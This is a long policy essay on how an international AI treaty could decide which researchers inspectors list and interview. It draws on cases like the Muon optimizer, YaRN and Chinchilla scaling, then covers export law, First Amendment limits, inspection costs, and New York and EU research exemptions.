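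Finding the directions exactly would take too long. Muon scales the grid so that no strength exceeds 1, then multiplies the grid by itself in a fixed combination, five times over. Each round turns every strength x into

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose one direction has a strength of 1 and another 0.01. Over five rounds, the weak one goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The strong one goes to 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and 0.70, so the hundredfold difference between them disappears. Five rounds are enough because Jordan found that the strengths only need to end up between 0.7 and 1.3. He estimates that the extra arithmetic would add about 0.5 percent to the computation for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

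Jordan's own tests were small. A model of 1.5 billion parameters trained with Muon matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning after 10 hours on eight H100s. With AdamW, this took 13.3 hours. At full capacity, those chips perform about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 10 hours, or 3 percent of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Jordan wrote that he did not know whether Muon would work on models above 20 billion parameters trained on more than a trillion tokens.

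Moonshot AI had the computing power to find out. Within months it used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company modified Muon by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and by adjusting the size of the updates to different parameters. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW for the same result.

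Moonshot then used Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on making Muon easier to scale, attributes this success partly to luck. Earlier releases of PyTorch and of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon, but newer releases don't. The maintainers who chose that layout unknowingly helped a frontier method, so a rule based on contributions would have had to cover them too.

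Other developers followed. The blogger varunneal adds the Chinese model GLM 4.5 to the list. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Muon for most of its model because training was faster and more stable, and kept AdamW for the rest. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar division. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has seven authors. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, then at MIT, had recommended the repeated multiplication it uses in a paper on optimizer theory. Yuchen Jin paid for most of the computing time and ran the larger tests. Others reduced the computation needed or found which parts of the network to treat separately. A list of frontier company staff drawn up in September 2024 would probably have included none of the seven.

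Officials would have struggled to judge Muon's importance even if they had been watching. It reduced computation by about a quarter in Jordan's runs and about half in Moonshot's. The narrower Article VIII in the MIRI draft restricts methods that "dramatically reduce" computation, so Muon might have become restricted only after a company had tested it at scale, when its code had been public for months.

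Muon's success does not justify listing every contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compares the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli* and thinks it is unlikely to help large developers much. Muon is a strong counterexample, but the comparison fits most of the small refinements that have cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes.

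Some entrants now use AI agents. Over about 10,000 runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. They needed fresh human records to keep improving. People like Jordan therefore still matter, and for now inspectors could still interview them.

### The Reddit post behind YaRN

Attention compares all the tokens in a text at once, so a transformer needs some way to represent each token's position. Most current models use rotary embeddings, which split each token's query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs that rotate quickly distinguish neighbouring words, while the slower ones track long distances. If developers train a model on passages of 4,000 tokens, the training never covers the larger angles in a 16,000-token passage, so the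 model's output on such a passage is poor.

In June 2023 researchers at Meta and a hobbyist with the handle kaiokendev separately proposed dividing every position by four, which squeezes the long passage into the familiar range. But this also squeezes neighbouring words together. A Reddit user called bloc97 soon suggested slowing the pairs by different amounts. Pair number d, counting from zero, normally turns by b^(−2d/n) radians per token, where n is the length of the query and the base b is 10,000. To stretch the model's range by a factor of s, bloc97 replaced b with

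b′ = b × s^(n/(n−2))

If n is 128 and s is 4, the base rises to about 40,900. The fastest pair turns at its original speed, the slowest at a quarter of its original speed, and pairs in the middle at about half. The model doesn't have to be trained further.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) built on this idea. It found that bloc97's method worked better than dividing the positions in models without extra training, but worse once models were trained further on long texts. YaRN's own version needed a tenth as many tokens as earlier methods and 2.5 times fewer training steps. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V3 from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and OpenAI used it in its gpt-oss models. Meta also raised the base to 1,000,000 in its Code Llama models.

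*YaRN* cites the Reddit user by his handle, bloc97, and a note on its first page identifies him as Bowen Peng, the lead author. The treaty body could have learned his identity within months by reading the paper. Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle list Nous Research, a company that releases open models, as their affiliation. Honglu Fan lists EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. Enrico Shippole lists only accounts on X and GitHub, so a rule that relied on employers would have missed him.

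If Peng had kept his pseudonym, his own government could not have declared him. The platform he used might have had his email address, but it could be in another country. A treaty could let inspectors ask the platform's host state to identify an account's owner after a specific and serious discovery. Registering everyone who posts machine-learning code would require platforms to collect far more personal information, and people who wanted to hide could still give a false name.

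### Published software and weights in US export law

Jordan and Peng needed no licence to post their methods, because US export regulations do not normally cover material posted without restrictions, whoever downloads it. The rule for published material applies whether or not the author is doing research, so their posts did not have to meet the fundamental-research test.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended controls to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. That threshold was about 16 times the computation used to train Apertus. A well-funded university lab running 16 H100s at full capacity would need about two centuries to reach it.

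*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the exemption to guarding a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". Its author concludes that no workable fix has emerged, because nobody can recall weights after publication and American courts protect code as speech. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and has since rescinded the weight control.

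The government can still control particular models. Harvard Law Review identifies the letter Anthropic received in June 2026 as an "is informed" requirement, by which the Commerce Department tells a company directly that it needs a licence. The French consultancy inno3 argues that such orders do not in principle apply to a genuinely published model, because the regulations do not cover it. That protection begins only when the developer posts the model. Until then, officials who knew of a planned release could probably try to stop it by letter, although the developer might answer that the model came from fundamental research.

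Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer withhold them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials have nevertheless considered restricting Chinese open models, in retaliation for what they allege was copying from American ones. The article opposes a ban but wants open developers to have the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. Such a duty would fall on an organisation, so a government would not learn from it which individuals had the skill to train the model.

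### The First Amendment

An agreement that restricted publishing would also have to comply with the US Constitution, which no treaty can override. American courts have treated source code as speech since the dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that programmers use source code to express ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

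Muon, much like Bernstein's program, consists of a few dozen lines of code and some mathematics, so a ban on posting it would be hard to defend. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which Scher co-wrote, concludes that the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not model weights. The main reason, which Rozenshtein gives in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), is that people read source code to learn each other's ideas, but nobody reads billions of parameters, which mostly serve as instructions to a machine.

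Others think weights deserve more protection. An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and have a strong claim to be "pure speech", which would make restrictions very hard to justify. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot may express an opinion that nobody at the company holds, so its output is hard to see as one person's communication to another. It still accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

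Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends the outputs on two other grounds. He argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's goals. If courts accepted the editorial argument, a treaty rule about data filtering could face a challenge even if it did not cover weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme.

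The purpose of a rule may matter more than what kind of file it covers. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from an American free-speech group, applies the Supreme Court's test for conduct that also carries a message. The government may regulate such conduct if all of the following hold:

1. It has the constitutional power to do so.
2. The rule serves an important interest.
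3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts speech no more than necessary.

A limit on the size of training runs could pass, because the government is worried about the resulting model. A ban on posting Muon would probably fail the third condition, because its purpose would be to stop readers from learning the method. Officials would then have to meet a much stricter test, perhaps by showing a specific and grave danger.

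Review before publication also raises the problem of prior restraint, in which the government must approve speech before anyone hears it. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, made this objection to the June licence letter. Review would be awkward in practice for open-source work. Scher observes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, such as in public code repositories, and that this would have to change for high-risk work. Entrants in the speedrun publish each small change as they make it, so a reviewer would have to approve each one before it was published.

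A personnel list could burden speech even though it does not stop anyone from publishing. The Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, and the First Amendment protects other anonymous writing too. A law that made Peng register because he had posted a method under the name bloc97 would attach a legal duty to anonymous speech. A law that made people register for running large training jobs or receiving a company's unpublished recipes would be much easier to defend in an American court, because the duty would follow from conduct.

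### The Chinchilla formula

Scaling papers pose a different problem, because their authors mostly publish measurements and not code. The best known is the Chinchilla paper of 2022, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token in text it has not seen.
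- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain in a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and B set how much error comes from a model that is too small and from too little data.
- α and β set how quickly each kind of error shrinks as N or D grows.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a planner with a fixed budget who doubles the model must halve the data. The formula shows which choice leaves less error. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted it in 2024 because the constants in the original paper did not match its data well. They estimated E at 1.82, A at 482, α at 0.348, B at 2,085 and β at 0.366. With those values, the formula gives the following results for Chinchilla and for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used a similar amount of computation.

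| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size (A/N^α) | Error from data (B/D^β) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too large for its data. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best plan makes the error from limited model size about equal to the error from limited data, as Chinchilla nearly does at 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with four times the computation should roughly double both the model and the data. Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. Apertus is the same size as Chinchilla but was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

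A secret project could learn all this in an afternoon and use the formula without access to Hoffmann or his colleagues. It would have to measure its own constants, which depend on the text and the network design, but it could start with small models.

### Who writes scaling papers

DeepMind employed the Chinchilla team, so a company list would have covered them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous, is a harder case because its lead author, Jared Kaplan, listed Johns Hopkins University first and OpenAI second, and gave a university email address. He was a physics professor, so a rule covering only computer science departments would have missed him, but a rule requiring companies to report outside researchers with access to their work would have covered him. He later co-founded Anthropic, where any company rule would apply.

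Kaplan's paper also shows that influence is a poor measure of a method's value. It advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make their models bigger. With four times the computation, they would have made a model 2.75 times as large and trained it on only 1.45 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that this approach, which was roughly the one Gopher's developers had taken, wasted much of the computation.

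Academics do write scaling papers, usually about narrower subjects. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, most of them at universities such as Harvard and Stanford, studied the effects of storing each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. They found that the more text a model is trained on, the more its performance can drop when developers reduce its precision after training. They did more than 465 runs, training models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. Each run therefore used at most about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, under 3 percent of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

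Other academics have found scaling laws while training almost no models. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues at the University of Toronto and Stanford fitted their formulas to the test scores of about 100 models that others had already released. Epoch AI reanalyzed Chinchilla using data points read from a graph in the original paper. Chip inspections would have found nothing unusual in either project.

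### Authorship as a test

Drafters could require states to list any academic or open-source contributor who had written an influential paper on training methods or scaling. Inspectors could easily check each state's list against names compiled from public papers, without asking the state's permission. A state cannot remove a well-known paper from other countries' libraries, so it would struggle to hide an author who had already published.

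Long author lists make the test much less precise. The reference list in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) names the Kimi K2 paper's authors alphabetically and passes 60 names while still on the letter L. An inspector could not tell from this who designed the training run and who checked the test scores. Some papers give more detail. DeepSeekMath, for example, names its core contributors, and Jordan's post explains what each person did for Muon. A treaty body could look for such statements but would have to take them on trust.

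The test would also miss many of the people who matter most. Companies that keep their methods secret do not name the people who invented them. Someone who published before joining such a company would be listed for old work, while a colleague hired straight from university might not appear. A test based on conference papers would have missed Jordan, because he published Muon in a blog post. A test that counted blog posts and code would include a huge number of people whose methods never worked. Jordan complains that the literature is full of optimizers that were claimed to beat AdamW but were never adopted.

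Listing an author does not restrict access to the paper. If inspectors had listed Kaplan, Hoffmann and Peng the day after they published, every other group would still have had their results. Scher expects that even if frontier companies kept their methods secure, a secret project could learn from open-source work that is perhaps several months behind theirs. Inspectors would want to interview an author for other reasons, such as to learn what they know but left out of the paper. That matters more for people who have run large training jobs than for someone who fitted curves to published scores.

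A rule based on authorship could make matters worse. If being named on a paper led to interviews and travel checks, some authors would publish under pseudonyms or ask colleagues to leave their names off, and inspectors would lose their best public evidence of who knows what. Authorship is therefore better used to decide whom to look into than whom to list.

### Reading the literature

Inspectors could instead follow publications, as the IAEA does in its safeguards work. In 2004 its analysts read papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority and noticed undeclared uranium experiments. The agency later reported several failures to declare material and activities, but it did not conclude that Egypt was building a weapon. Scher thinks the practice of monitoring publications would transfer easily to public AI research.

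The Egyptian scientists had published openly, so the analysts only had to compare their papers with the state's declarations. Someone who broke an AI treaty out of conviction might publish just as openly. A treaty body could also have followed the speedrun from its public logs and seen Muon's record in October 2024. Recognising Muon's importance would have been harder, because so many optimizers fail. Analysts could improve their odds by watching for methods that survive repeated competition or that PyTorch's maintainers adopt.

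In the most famous case of reading journals for nuclear secrets, the clue was an absence of papers. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He found no response. American journals had stopped carrying papers on fission, and the leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing altogether. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one.

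Flyorov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and a committee led by Gregory Breit reviewed what they submitted. His letter may not have decided anything, though, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British bomb project. Historians disagree about how much he influenced the government. The *Physical Review* printed some of the withheld papers in 1946 with their original dates of receipt, so their authors kept the credit. A treaty body that blocked a student's thesis could protect her credit in a similar way.

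A gap in publishing is much better evidence about a group than about one person. Suppose 30,000 researchers each publish three papers a year on average, at random times. About 5 percent of them, or 1,500 people, would publish nothing in a given year by chance, and inspectors could not investigate them all. The chance that ten such researchers in one laboratory would all publish nothing for six months is about one in three million. Colleagues often write papers together, so the real chance is higher, but inspectors would still have reason to ask why a whole laboratory had stopped publishing.

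Flyorov's inference also depended on the silence being new. Frontier AI companies already hold back many of their methods for commercial reasons, so inspectors could learn little from their silence about a secret government project. University research is still open enough for a sudden gap to stand out. A treaty that banned publication on a topic would remove even this signal, because law-abiding laboratories would stop publishing at the same time as secret ones. Inspectors would then have to ask people directly what they were working on.

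## Five coverage rules tested on the same cases

Before inspectors can question people, a treaty has to specify who is on their personnel list. Almost any such list would include the technical staff of frontier companies. The five rules below all include them and differ only in how they treat everyone else. The rules are simplified versions of choices that negotiators would face, and none comes from a treaty text.

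- Publication rule: the state lists anyone who, in the past five years, has published a paper, post or code on a restricted subject or one adjacent to it.
- Institutional exemption: the state lists nobody who is based at a university or works on an open-source project.
- Fundamental-research test: the state lists people who do restricted or adjacent work, unless they intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication.
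- Access rule: the state lists anyone, whoever employs them, who can run large training jobs at a monitored computing facility or has seen a developer's unpublished methods. The entry expires three years after the access ends.
- Outreach: the state keeps no names outside companies. An agency explains the restrictions to universities and open-source projects, and gives researchers a confidential way to report violations.

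Researchers who obey a ban don't publish prohibited work, so after a few years the publication rule would mostly cover people whose research the treaty permits.

Drafters would have to define "large" for the access rule. The MIRI draft puts inspectors in any facility with more than 16 H100s, so a rule that counted every account holder at such a facility would list climate scientists who use the Swiss Alps supercomputer. The draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP for a single run is a better trigger, but a group could stay under it by splitting its work into smaller runs. Also counting each person's total over a year would prevent this. If the annual limit were also 10^22 FLOP, though, a student who kept one H100 busy for four months would reach it. An annual limit of 10^23 FLOP takes about three H100s running at full capacity all year, which is more than most students use. The access rule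 below applies at 10^22 FLOP for one run or 10^23 FLOP for a year.

### Six people under five rules

The test cases are a mix of people drafters would argue about:

- A theorist proves theorems about why neural networks work on data they haven't seen. She publishes everything and needs only a laptop.
- A doctoral student spends twelve weeks as an intern at a frontier company and has never published.
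- A contributor known only by an online handle posts new optimizers, tested on eight H100s at home.
- A university team trains an open-weight model on a national supercomputer, as the Apertus engineers did.
- A former company researcher co-wrote a famous scaling paper four years ago, then left to model ocean currents at a university.
- A professor of machine learning consults for a frontier developer one day a week.

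| Case | Publication rule | Institutional exemption | Fundamental-research test | Access rule | Outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Company intern | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Listed if interns count as staff |
| Pseudonymous contributor | Should be listed, but the state has no name | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
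| Supercomputer team | Authors listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Former scaling author | Listed for one more year | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Consulting professor | Listed for her papers | Not listed | Listed for her consulting | Listed | Listed if consultants count as staff |

Listing someone is useful if an interview with that person, or the person's disappearance, would tell inspectors something they couldn't learn from journals. By that standard, the intern, the supercomputer team and the consultant belong on the list, and the theorist and the former scaling author do not. Only the access rule classifies all five cases correctly.

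The publication rule makes the opposite mistake on three of the cases. It lists the theorist and the oceanographer but misses the intern, who may have spent the summer reading a company's training recipe. It lists the consultant for her published papers, and her entry would record those, but inspectors would want to know what the company had shown her.

The institutional exemption does worst on the consultant, because her main post at a university is enough to keep her off the list. Its exemption for open-source work is riskier still, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' weights and their engineers could claim to be working on open-source projects. To avoid exempting some frontier work, drafters would have to exclude companies, or models above some size, from the open-source exemption.

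Under the fundamental-research test, the supercomputer team is exempt because its model is open, although few people outside companies have scarcer skills. If the test applied to each project, as it does in export law, the consultant would be exempt four days a week and covered on the fifth. A personnel list must either include her or leave her out, so the rule would have to list anyone with at least one project that fails the test.

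No rule works for the pseudonymous contributor. The publication rule would give his government a duty it couldn't perform, and since every country has such people, every state would be in breach from the first day. Iraq's experience with incomplete lists suggests how a suspicious rival might interpret the missing names. Outreach helps most here, because a notice on a code-hosting site can reach someone whose name nobody knows. If a company later hires him, as OpenAI hired the inventor of Muon, he goes on the list in the ordinary way.

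The access rule also has a gap. If one of the theorist's theorems led to a training method that saved 90 percent of the computation, she would for the moment know something every developer wants. The rule would still leave her out, because she has seen no developer's secrets and used no monitored chips. Drafters could extend "unpublished methods" to include a researcher's own, but inspectors would learn of the method only if she reported it. A state could list her when she reported it through the MIRI draft's channel for accidental discoveries, and remove her later.

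### How many people, and how the drafters counted them

Scher and colleagues give several head counts in their notes on Article IX, and the footnotes show how solid each one is.

The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors credited on six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708, because Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists and other companies may have strong researchers too. The estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it could be too high or too low, because a credit list may include people who only tested or managed a model and omit people who worked on something else.

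They also write that a much smaller group, "likely numbering in the hundreds", is critical to frontier development. They call this a common belief and support it with one interview. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Inspectors couldn't turn one executive's view of whom he would hire into a list, since companies would disagree about the names and have good reason to keep their own choices private.

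The figure of about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences has no derivation. It presumably includes company staff already counted in the 5,000, recruiters, and students who attended one workshop, and it may count anyone who went to three conferences three times. It leaves out researchers who couldn't get a visa or pay the fee. It is the best available stand-in for the number of people the publication rule would list, but it is only roughly right.

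For comparison, the drafters estimate that the main chip companies have about a million employees, based on published staff figures of 896,000. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, based on figures such as the 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### What the inspections would cost

Suppose each listed person takes two inspector-days a year. A half-day interview with one American and one Chinese inspector in the room uses one day, and preparation and the written report use the other. An inspector who works 200 days a year can handle 100 people. Suppose also that one interview in a hundred wrongly suggests a violation.

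| Group | People | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical researchers, taking "hundreds" as 300 | 300 | 600 | 3 | 3 |
| Company technical staff | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Access rule | 8,100 | 16,200 | 81 | 81 |
| Conference attendees | 70,000 | 140,000 | 700 | 700 |

The access rule's figure includes guesses of 500 interns, 300 consultants, 800 people at twenty public computing centres, and 1,500 people who left the companies in the past three years. Even if the true numbers were twice as high, the rule would cover about 11,000 people and need about 110 inspectors.

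For comparison, about 870 people work in the IAEA's safeguards department, and a core group of about 275 inspectors regularly visits sites, according to *Safeguards*, an issue of the agency's bulletin. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number in its headline, perhaps because it counts people who travel less often. Interviewing company staff would take fewer than a fifth as many inspectors as the core group, while interviewing everyone who attends AI conferences would take two and a half times as many.

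That may still be too optimistic, because inspectors spend much of the year away from the people they inspect. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, which is about 51 days each across 275 people. If AI inspectors managed only 51 days of interviews and related work a year, covering company staff would take about 200 inspectors and covering conference attendees about 2,750. Interviews need less travel than reactor inspections, since many AI researchers live in a few cities, so the real numbers probably lie between these estimates and the earlier ones.

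Nuclear inspectors also have equipment that monitors sites when they are away. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A seal on a container of uranium shows months later whether anyone has opened it. Nothing comparable exists for what a researcher knows. The agency is also already short of money. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) cites a growing workload and budget constraints, and the agency relies on voluntary contributions from member states to improve its methods. Governments that hesitate to fund inspections of nuclear material might not pay for 700 people to interview academics.

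False alarms also add to inspectors' workload. If each took 20 inspector-days to clear, 50 would occupy five more inspectors for a year. Seven hundred would take 14,000 inspector-days, as many as the IAEA spent at nuclear sites in 2023.

The share of alarms that are real matters as much as their number. Suppose ten people, all from the 5,000 company staff, have secretly joined a prohibited project, and the interviews expose all ten. If the list covered only company staff, inspectors would get 60 alarms, one in six of them real. If it covered 70,000 people, they would get 710, one in 71 of them real. After many false alarms, inspectors may investigate new ones less carefully.

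Supporters of a long list can fairly reply that inspectors don't have to interview everyone every year. Fifty inspectors could question 5,000 people chosen at random from the 70,000. If a secret project had taken twenty listed people, the chance that inspectors called at least one of them in a given year would be about 77 percent, and the state would have to produce that person or explain the absence. Random interviews therefore make the publication rule much less work to enforce than the table suggests. But the same fifty inspectors could instead interview all 5,000 company staff, the group from which a secret project would be most likely to recruit. With random interviews, the 65,000 people not chosen each year would also still carry the burdens of being listed and the fear of being chosen.

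### Would an exemption move the work into universities?

Critics of an exemption for universities could argue like this:

1. Listed company researchers would face interviews and have to report changes of job.
2. Researchers doing the same work at an exempt university would face neither.
3. Some researchers, and some companies that fund research, would therefore move restricted work to universities.
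4. Restricted work would end up where inspectors know least about it.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it, since no such list exists. Its weight depends on who would do the moving.

A law-abiding researcher would gain little by leaving a frontier company to get off the list. The MIRI draft's research bans apply everywhere, so an exemption would spare her some paperwork and an interview but would not make prohibited research legal. She would also give up most of her computing power, moving from the company's cluster to 16 shared H100s, and probably much of her salary. Few people would do that to avoid two days of questions.

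A company has more to gain if it wants early work done quietly, because it could fund a university group and take over anything promising. About a third of the methods in Barnett's catalogue were within reach of a group with eight H100s. For larger experiments, the company would have to lend its own chips, which are in monitored facilities. A university exemption could therefore move early, small-scale research into universities, but not the larger experiments needed to confirm the results.

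An exemption would most benefit a government with a secret project, which could transfer forty engineers to a university institute and lawfully drop their names from its list. Without the exemption, it would have to submit a false list, a violation that other states can discover and prove. The transfer would be easy to arrange on paper, since many researchers already belong to both a company and a university. The Western-funded projects for Russian weapons scientists suggest that institutions also relabel researchers when it suits them.

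Displacement is therefore a serious objection to exempting people based on where they work, but a weak one to leaving most academics off the list. Under the access rule, the engineers who move to a university keep their entries for three years, and longer if they go on using monitored chips.

Other rules would displace work too. The publication rule would give people a reason to post anonymously or not at all. Under the fundamental-research test, a researcher with a dangerous new method could stay off the list by publishing it, which is the worst outcome for a treaty meant to limit methods. The access rule would push people towards clusters below the thresholds. That is probably the least harmful of these effects, since researchers without large clusters struggle to confirm which ideas work at scale.

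### How AI laws word their research exemptions

In two existing laws, legislators have tried to exempt research without exempting everyone who claims to do it. Both laws regulate organisations and models, and neither creates a personnel list.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.

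The amended text published by the New York State Senate still exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026) shows the same wording in the codified law. Because "to the extent" ties the exemption to an activity, a university that trained a model to sell would be covered for that model and exempt for its other research. A personnel rule with the same wording would list the consulting professor for her work at the company but not for her papers.

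The law would also cover some work that companies moved into a university. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trained such a model or "initiated the training of" one, so a company that paid a college to train a model for it would probably still count as the developer. A 2025 draft from the New York State Senate made the new owner responsible when a developer transferred all its rights in a model, but the final definitions contain no such rule. A company that bought a finished model from a university might therefore have no obligations until it trained the model further.

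The second exemption has no such limit. The law does not apply at all to Empire AI, which WRVO (2025) describes as a public-private consortium for AI research and development, housed at the University at Buffalo. In the supercomputer case, then, New York exempts the consortium whatever its computers are used for. The exemption has little practical effect for now, because a centre with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations. A treaty with MIRI's much lower thresholds could not safely include the same exemption, since that centre could reach 10^24 in about twelve days.

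Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's comparable law, SB 53, uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue but has no exemption for academic institutions. Universities there fall outside the law only because none trains models that large. The biggest ones take in billions of dollars a year, so the revenue threshold wouldn't exempt them.

The New York law requires large developers to give the state the names of three contact people and, if privately held, of everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company. Legislators wanted someone to hold responsible, and they chose these contacts and owners. The law does not require developers to name researchers.

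The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts research by its purpose and its timing. Article 2 excludes systems and models made and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Neither exemption mentions universities, so the second covers a company's laboratory as much as a professor's. This suits a law about products, because an unreleased model can't yet harm a customer. A treaty meant to stop certain methods from being developed would have to cover the research that the Act exempts.

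The Act's open-source provisions are more useful to treaty drafters because they have a ceiling. Developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage instructions under a free licence are exempt from preparing the technical documents that other developers must give regulators and downstream companies. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Apertus, at about 6.3 × 10^24, is below that threshold. A treaty could set a lower ceiling. At 10^22 FLOP, the supercomputer team would stay on the list, but nearly everyone who contributes to open-source projects would be exempt.

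### When AI agents do the research

All five rules assume that people do the research. AI agents (models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) weaken that assumption, though how quickly is disputed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't public, so the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for renting chips, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

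The agents did all the engineering without human help, but Kirgis and colleagues rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course. In dozens of rounds of review, other AI systems never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs used less than half of their model budget. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, nearly all the failures recurred.

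Two papers are a small sample. The graders may also have been harsher than strangers would be, because they knew a machine had written the work and they had already answered the questions their own way, but the scores were too low for that to explain everything. Developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them. The result is best read as a snapshot of mid-2026, when the agents mainly lacked judgement.

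For a personnel list, the split between engineering and judgement matters more than the grades. A secret project that could hand its engineering to agents would need fewer people, so fewer would vanish from public work. Suppose 500 listed people leave frontier companies in an ordinary year. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about 22. If a secret project caused 100 extra departures, inspectors would have a clear signal. If agents did most of the engineering and the project took only 20 people, inspectors could not distinguish the extra departures from normal variation.

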